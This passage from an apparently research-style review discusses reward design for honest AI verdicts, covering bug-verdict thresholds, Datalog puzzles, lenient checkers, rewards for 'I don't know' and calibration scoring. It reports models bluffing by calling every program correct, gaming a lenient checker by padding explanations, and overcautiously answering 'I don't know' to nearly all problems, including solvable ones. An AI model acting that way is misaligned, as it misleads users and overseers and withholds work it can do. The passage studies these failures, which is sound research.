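This calculation leaves out the programs that have no bug. On those, CORRECT is the right verdict and earns *b*, while BUGGY earns nothing, so every group with both verdicts strengthens CORRECT. The model doesn't keep its verdicts on different programs separate, and some of that push reaches the buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest on buggy programs only if

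*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*.

Here *p̃* is the success rate with most weight on the programs where the model still gives both verdicts. It was 0.67 for the programming model. The correction *κ* is, on this task,

*κ* = *s* × *W*ₒ/*W*ₜ.

Each *W* is a sum of *h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the probability that the model answers BUGGY. *W*ₒ sums over the correct programs and *W*ₜ over the buggy ones. A program that the model calls BUGGY half the time adds 0.25, and one that always gets the same verdict adds nothing. The factor *s* measures how strongly training on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with training on other buggy programs. It would be 0 if the model treated the two kinds independently and 1 if it treated all programs alike.

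At the start of training, the correction raises the threshold for *pr*/*b* from 1 to about 2.1, so *r* must be nearly 2.9*b* for honesty to rise from the first step. But *κ* shrinks as the model's verdicts on the correct programs settle. If *pr*/*b* is between 1 and 2.1, honesty should therefore fall at first and recover later, provided the model is still making attempts by then.

### What happened on code

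Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on short Python programs, half correct and half altered in one place so that they failed a hidden test. The hidden tests could have confirmed CORRECT, but the researchers deliberately left them out of the reward so that each altered program would represent one whose bug the tests had missed. The table shows the programming model's results before training and after 100 steps at four ratios. The last column is the average of the two before it.

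| *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | All programs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |

Just below the threshold, the model ended up calling every program correct. At 1.25, the predicted dip was so severe that the model flagged none of the buggy programs at step 30, and it was still recovering when training ended.

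At a ratio of 3, the push towards answering BUGGY also affected the model's answers on correct programs, and it called more than half of them buggy. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, called 48 percent of the correct programs buggy. It now caught 87 percent of the bugs, but its overall accuracy was the same as before training. The theory had predicted a ceiling for both models at a ratio of about 2.2.

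Whether a ratio of 3 is too high also depends on what the reader can check. If half of the programs are buggy, the programming model's verdict of CORRECT is right 87 percent of the time after training at 3, compared with 75 percent at 2 and 70 percent before training. The model trained at 3 also gives many false BUGGY verdicts, but each comes with an input, and a reader who can run the program on that input will see that the program handles it properly. Training at 3 therefore moves more of the errors to the verdict that this reader can check. A reader who can't run programs is better off with the model trained at 2.

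Training on one kind of program also affects how the model judges the other. When the researchers trained the model at 1.25 on buggy programs alone, the dip disappeared, and after ten steps the model caught 92 percent of bugs instead of 26 percent. But by step 30 it called every correct program buggy.

### A logic task and a lottery

For a more controlled test, the researchers used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules, such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and the model has to say whether a goal follows from them. It supports an answer of DERIVABLE with a proof, and an answer of UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. The researchers gave a reward of *b* for DERIVABLE without a valid proof, so that DERIVABLE would have the role that CORRECT has on code.

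On the easier puzzles, where *p* was 0.77, the results matched the threshold well at most ratios. Runs at 0.8 or below stopped giving the verdict UNDERIVABLE. By the end, runs at 1.07 or above were giving it on at least 94 percent of the underivable puzzles. At 0.95, just below the threshold, that rate fell sharply in all four runs but recovered to between 68 and 85 percent.

Those recoveries happened because *p* rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. A checker rewards only valid certificates, so the model got better at writing them. That raised *pr*/*b* to about 1.07. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a "lottery" that rewarded UNDERIVABLE at random 77 percent of the time, whatever certificate came with it. The average reward was the same at the start, but better certificates earned nothing extra. All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed, as did every other lottery run below the threshold.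 This is good evidence that checking helped by improving the attempts and not just by rewarding them.

A model that calls every puzzle derivable may have lost the ability to distinguish derivable puzzles from underivable ones, in which case "bluff" would be the wrong word. To test this, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations before training and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. It gave a derivable puzzle a higher score than an underivable one 92 to 99 percent of the time, so the models still distinguished the two. But the scores had shifted, and the classifier would have been a poor lie detector with its original cut-off, which labelled 55 to 98 percent of the underivable puzzles as derivable.

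### Paying generously first

Because training under a checker raises *p*, a developer can start with a high *r* and reduce it later. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest reducing *r* once the model's current success rate times the new *r*/*b* exceeds 1.

On the harder puzzles *p* was 0.66, so an *r*/*b* of 1.39 made the product of *p* and *r*/*b* only 0.92. In three runs trained at that ratio from the start, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 4 and 15 percent and ended between 20 and 47 percent. After a generous first phase had raised *p* to 0.77, the same ratio gave a product of 1.07. In three runs that started from that model, the share of honest verdicts never fell below 67 percent and ended at about 80 percent.

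The comparison is a little uneven, because the first phase added 200 training steps. Applying the schedule to code would also be a problem, because the first phase rewarded only valid certificates. This works in Datalog, where both verdicts can have a certificate, but on code a CORRECT verdict would never be rewarded, and training would push the model to call every program buggy. For the easier puzzles, the first phase used a ratio of 3, the same ratio that produced the false BUGGY verdicts on code. The researchers tested the schedule only on Datalog, so it is unproven for the kind of task that needs it.

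The models were also small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and trained for at most 200 steps on artificial puzzles, deliberately damaged programs and school mathematics. The researchers ran each ratio on code only once. The threshold depends on a detail of the training method, since the standard version also divides by the spread of rewards within the group. The researchers calculate that this would move the threshold on the easier puzzles to *r* = *b*. A developer can use the comparison between a sure payoff and an uncertain one, but would need to measure the threshold again for any other model.

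### Checkers that accept too much

A checker can also be too lenient about the certificate itself. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* using access rules, which are programs that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. The model had to explain a decision by citing the features behind it. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a computer can work out exactly which features decide each case.

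The lenient checker accepted an explanation if the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing every feature always passed. After 150 steps of training, the model's explanations averaged 0.940 on the checker, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three determined the decision. Models trained on the exact score averaged 0.871.

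Two other faulty checkers did harm. One checked only whether the model had named the right decision, which it nearly always had. Since every answer in a group then earned the same reward, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The other was wrong 15 percent of the time about whether a feature had been cited, and the true scores fell to 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs. A checker that used an outdated version of the rules did no measurable harm, because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

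Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that developers measure how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations before training a model against it, and that they err on the side of strictness. The advice about measuring is easier to accept, because random noise did nearly as much damage as leniency. When the researchers repeated the experiments with other software and models, the lenient checker always did some harm, but less than half as much as in the original runs. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

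A possible remedy is to combine the checker with examples of human work. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to distinguish human answers from the first model's, then multiplied the checker's score by the second model's estimate of the probability that the answer was human. On an arithmetic task with a deliberately flawed checker, this raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent with very little cheating, whereas ordinary training produced a model that exploited the flaw. But the method can discourage only tricks that look unlike human work, and people also pad their reasons and declare faulty programs correct.

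### Paying for "I don't know"

"I don't know" is harder to reward than an answer because a checker can compare an answer with a reference but has nothing to compare an admission of ignorance with. If training rewards "I don't know", the model gets the same reward whether or not it could have answered, so saying "I don't know" becomes a guaranteed way to be rewarded.

If it pays nothing, the model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten popular benchmarks scored answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t*, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. An answer with probability *c* of being right then earns

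*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.9, for example, needs a penalty of 9.

That is the best policy for a perfectly informed test-taker, but training may not produce it. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school mathematics with such penalties. It was right 70 percent of the time when it answered. With a penalty of about 9.4, equivalent to a threshold of 0.90, it learned to say "I don't know" to at least 99 percent of new problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a penalty of 2.9, it still answered 94 percent, because its accuracy rose past the threshold during training.

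Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) got better results with a milder scheme in *TruthRL*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult. They set the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know", *a*. If an answer has probability *c* of being right, its expected reward is 2*c* − 1, which is higher than *a* when *c* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2.

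| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence above which answering pays | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and lowered right answers by fewer than four points. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best choice, but they judge by right answers minus wrong answers, the same scale they used in training. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 lowered right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. A reward of 0.5 is therefore better for a user who loses more than about 1.7 times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

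### Scoring the stated confidence

Another approach avoids choosing a threshold by asking the model for an answer and a confidence *q*. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. It counts the model as answering whenever *q* is at least the threshold *t*. Averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues derived the same formula in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by subtracting the Brier score from the ordinary reward.

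A model gets the highest average score under this formula by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *c*, stating it scores *c*² on average, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60 percent confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100 percent.

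Damani and colleagues tested the formula on questions that required combining several passages. Accuracy was almost the same as with the ordinary reward, at 62.1 percent compared with 63.0, and the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers was 0.03 instead of 0.37. Wherever a reference answer exists, the formula seems to me a better incentive than a fixed reward for "I don't know". It doesn't help with a verdict such as CORRECT if the checker can't determine whether the verdict was right.

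### Checking whether the question had an answer

Human experts who want to look competent have a similar reason to guess. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models an official who asks a scientist whether a chemical is harmful. A competent scientist learns the answer if the research literature contains one, and otherwise learns that it doesn't. An incompetent scientist learns neither. The scientist mainly wants the official to think they are competent.

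Suppose, using invented figures, that half of scientists are competent and a quarter of such questions have an answer. If scientists without an answer say so, a scientist who says "I don't know" is competent with probability 0.375/0.875, or about 0.43. If the official later finds out whether the chemical was harmful, a wrong guess shows only that the scientist didn't know, so the official's estimate is still 0.43, while a lucky guess raises it to 1. Guessing can only help a scientist who doesn't know, so checking the answer doesn't get scientists to admit ignorance.

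The result changes if the official later finds out whether the question could have been answered. A competent scientist would have known that the literature had no answer, so a confident answer to an unanswerable question marks the speaker as incompetent. Competent scientists can safely admit ignorance. Incompetent ones who say "I don't know" are rated 0.5 if the question was unanswerable and 0 if it was answerable, for an average of 0.375. Those who guess are rated 1 if the question was answerable and 0 if it wasn't, for an average of 0.25, so incompetent scientists admit ignorance too. If half of the questions had answers, admitting ignorance would average 0.25 and guessing 0.5, so they would guess. Backus and Little likewise find that the temptation to guess grows when more questions are answerable.

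Developers, unlike the official, can reward "I don't know" directly, which is why Wei and colleagues' reward could work by checking answers alone. If developers also check whether a question is answerable, they can reward "I don't know" only where it is the right response. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) wrote mathematics problems made unanswerable by missing or ambiguous information. Ordinary training could cut a model's refusals on such problems by more than 80 percent. When these problems made up a tenth of the training data and refusal was rewarded only on them, appropriate refusals largely returned, with little loss of performance on solvable problems.

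A question that this model can't answer may still be answerable by others. Wei and colleagues tried to identify the questions their model couldn't answer by sampling 256 answers to each question before training and marking it as unknown if all were wrong. Rewarding "I don't know" on those questions improved results with the two-way reward but made them slightly worse with the three-way reward. They suggest that the marks became outdated as the model learned.

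### Whether honesty carries over to unscored statements

A checker scores only some of the kinds of statements a model will later make, so the effect of training on the rest matters. In experiments so far, training has made those other statements either better or worse, depending on how the reward treated uncertainty.

Rewarding only right answers seems to make models less honest on other questions. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way on one set of questions and tested it on six others. Its accuracy on those six hardly changed, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.40 to 0.46. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training with the confidence formula reduced the gap on the same sets to 0.21.

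Training that rewarded admissions of ignorance in one subject also affected answers in others. Shi and colleagues report that adding unanswerable mathematics problems to training improved behaviour on factual questions as well. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on factual questions, its wrong answers to school mathematics problems fell from 16.3 to 12.7 percent, and its right answers rose slightly. But a model can also learn to say "I don't know" without learning to judge when it doesn't know. For comparison, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the original model to write "I don't know" on factual questions it had always failed. The resulting model wrote this on 91 percent of school mathematics problems and solved only 2 percent, although the original model could solve 83 percent.

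A model's bad habits can also carry over to new data. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave their padding model real access policies it had never encountered, it still cited nearly every feature. It also got the highest overall score, because the score weighted completeness heavily enough to hide the padding.

Bottman and Oblomkov's measurements suggest one reason for this spread. At the start of training, a step moved their small models' verdicts on nearly every item by a similar amount, as if each model had a single general tendency to say BUGGY or CORRECT. Larger models may keep such tendencies more separate. Transfer can fail even between similar statements. One of the models that Zhou and colleagues trained to credit users' suggestions got worse at crediting tools.

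*Where and What to Reward?* found that a checker alone brought only limited gains on open-ended requests, whatever kind of prompt the model was trained on. But it measured quality rather than honesty, so it doesn't settle the question either.

All of these tests used questions whose answers the researchers knew. They show what happens to statements that training didn't score, but they are weaker evidence about statements that nobody can score, such as "I was reluctant to touch a second file." Developers can get somewhat better evidence by leaving some checkable statements out of the reward. For example, they could reward a coding assistant for accurately reporting its test runs but not the files it has read, and then compare both kinds of report with the logs. If false reports about files became more common while false reports about tests became rarer, that would be a reason to trust the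 assistant's uncheckable statements less.
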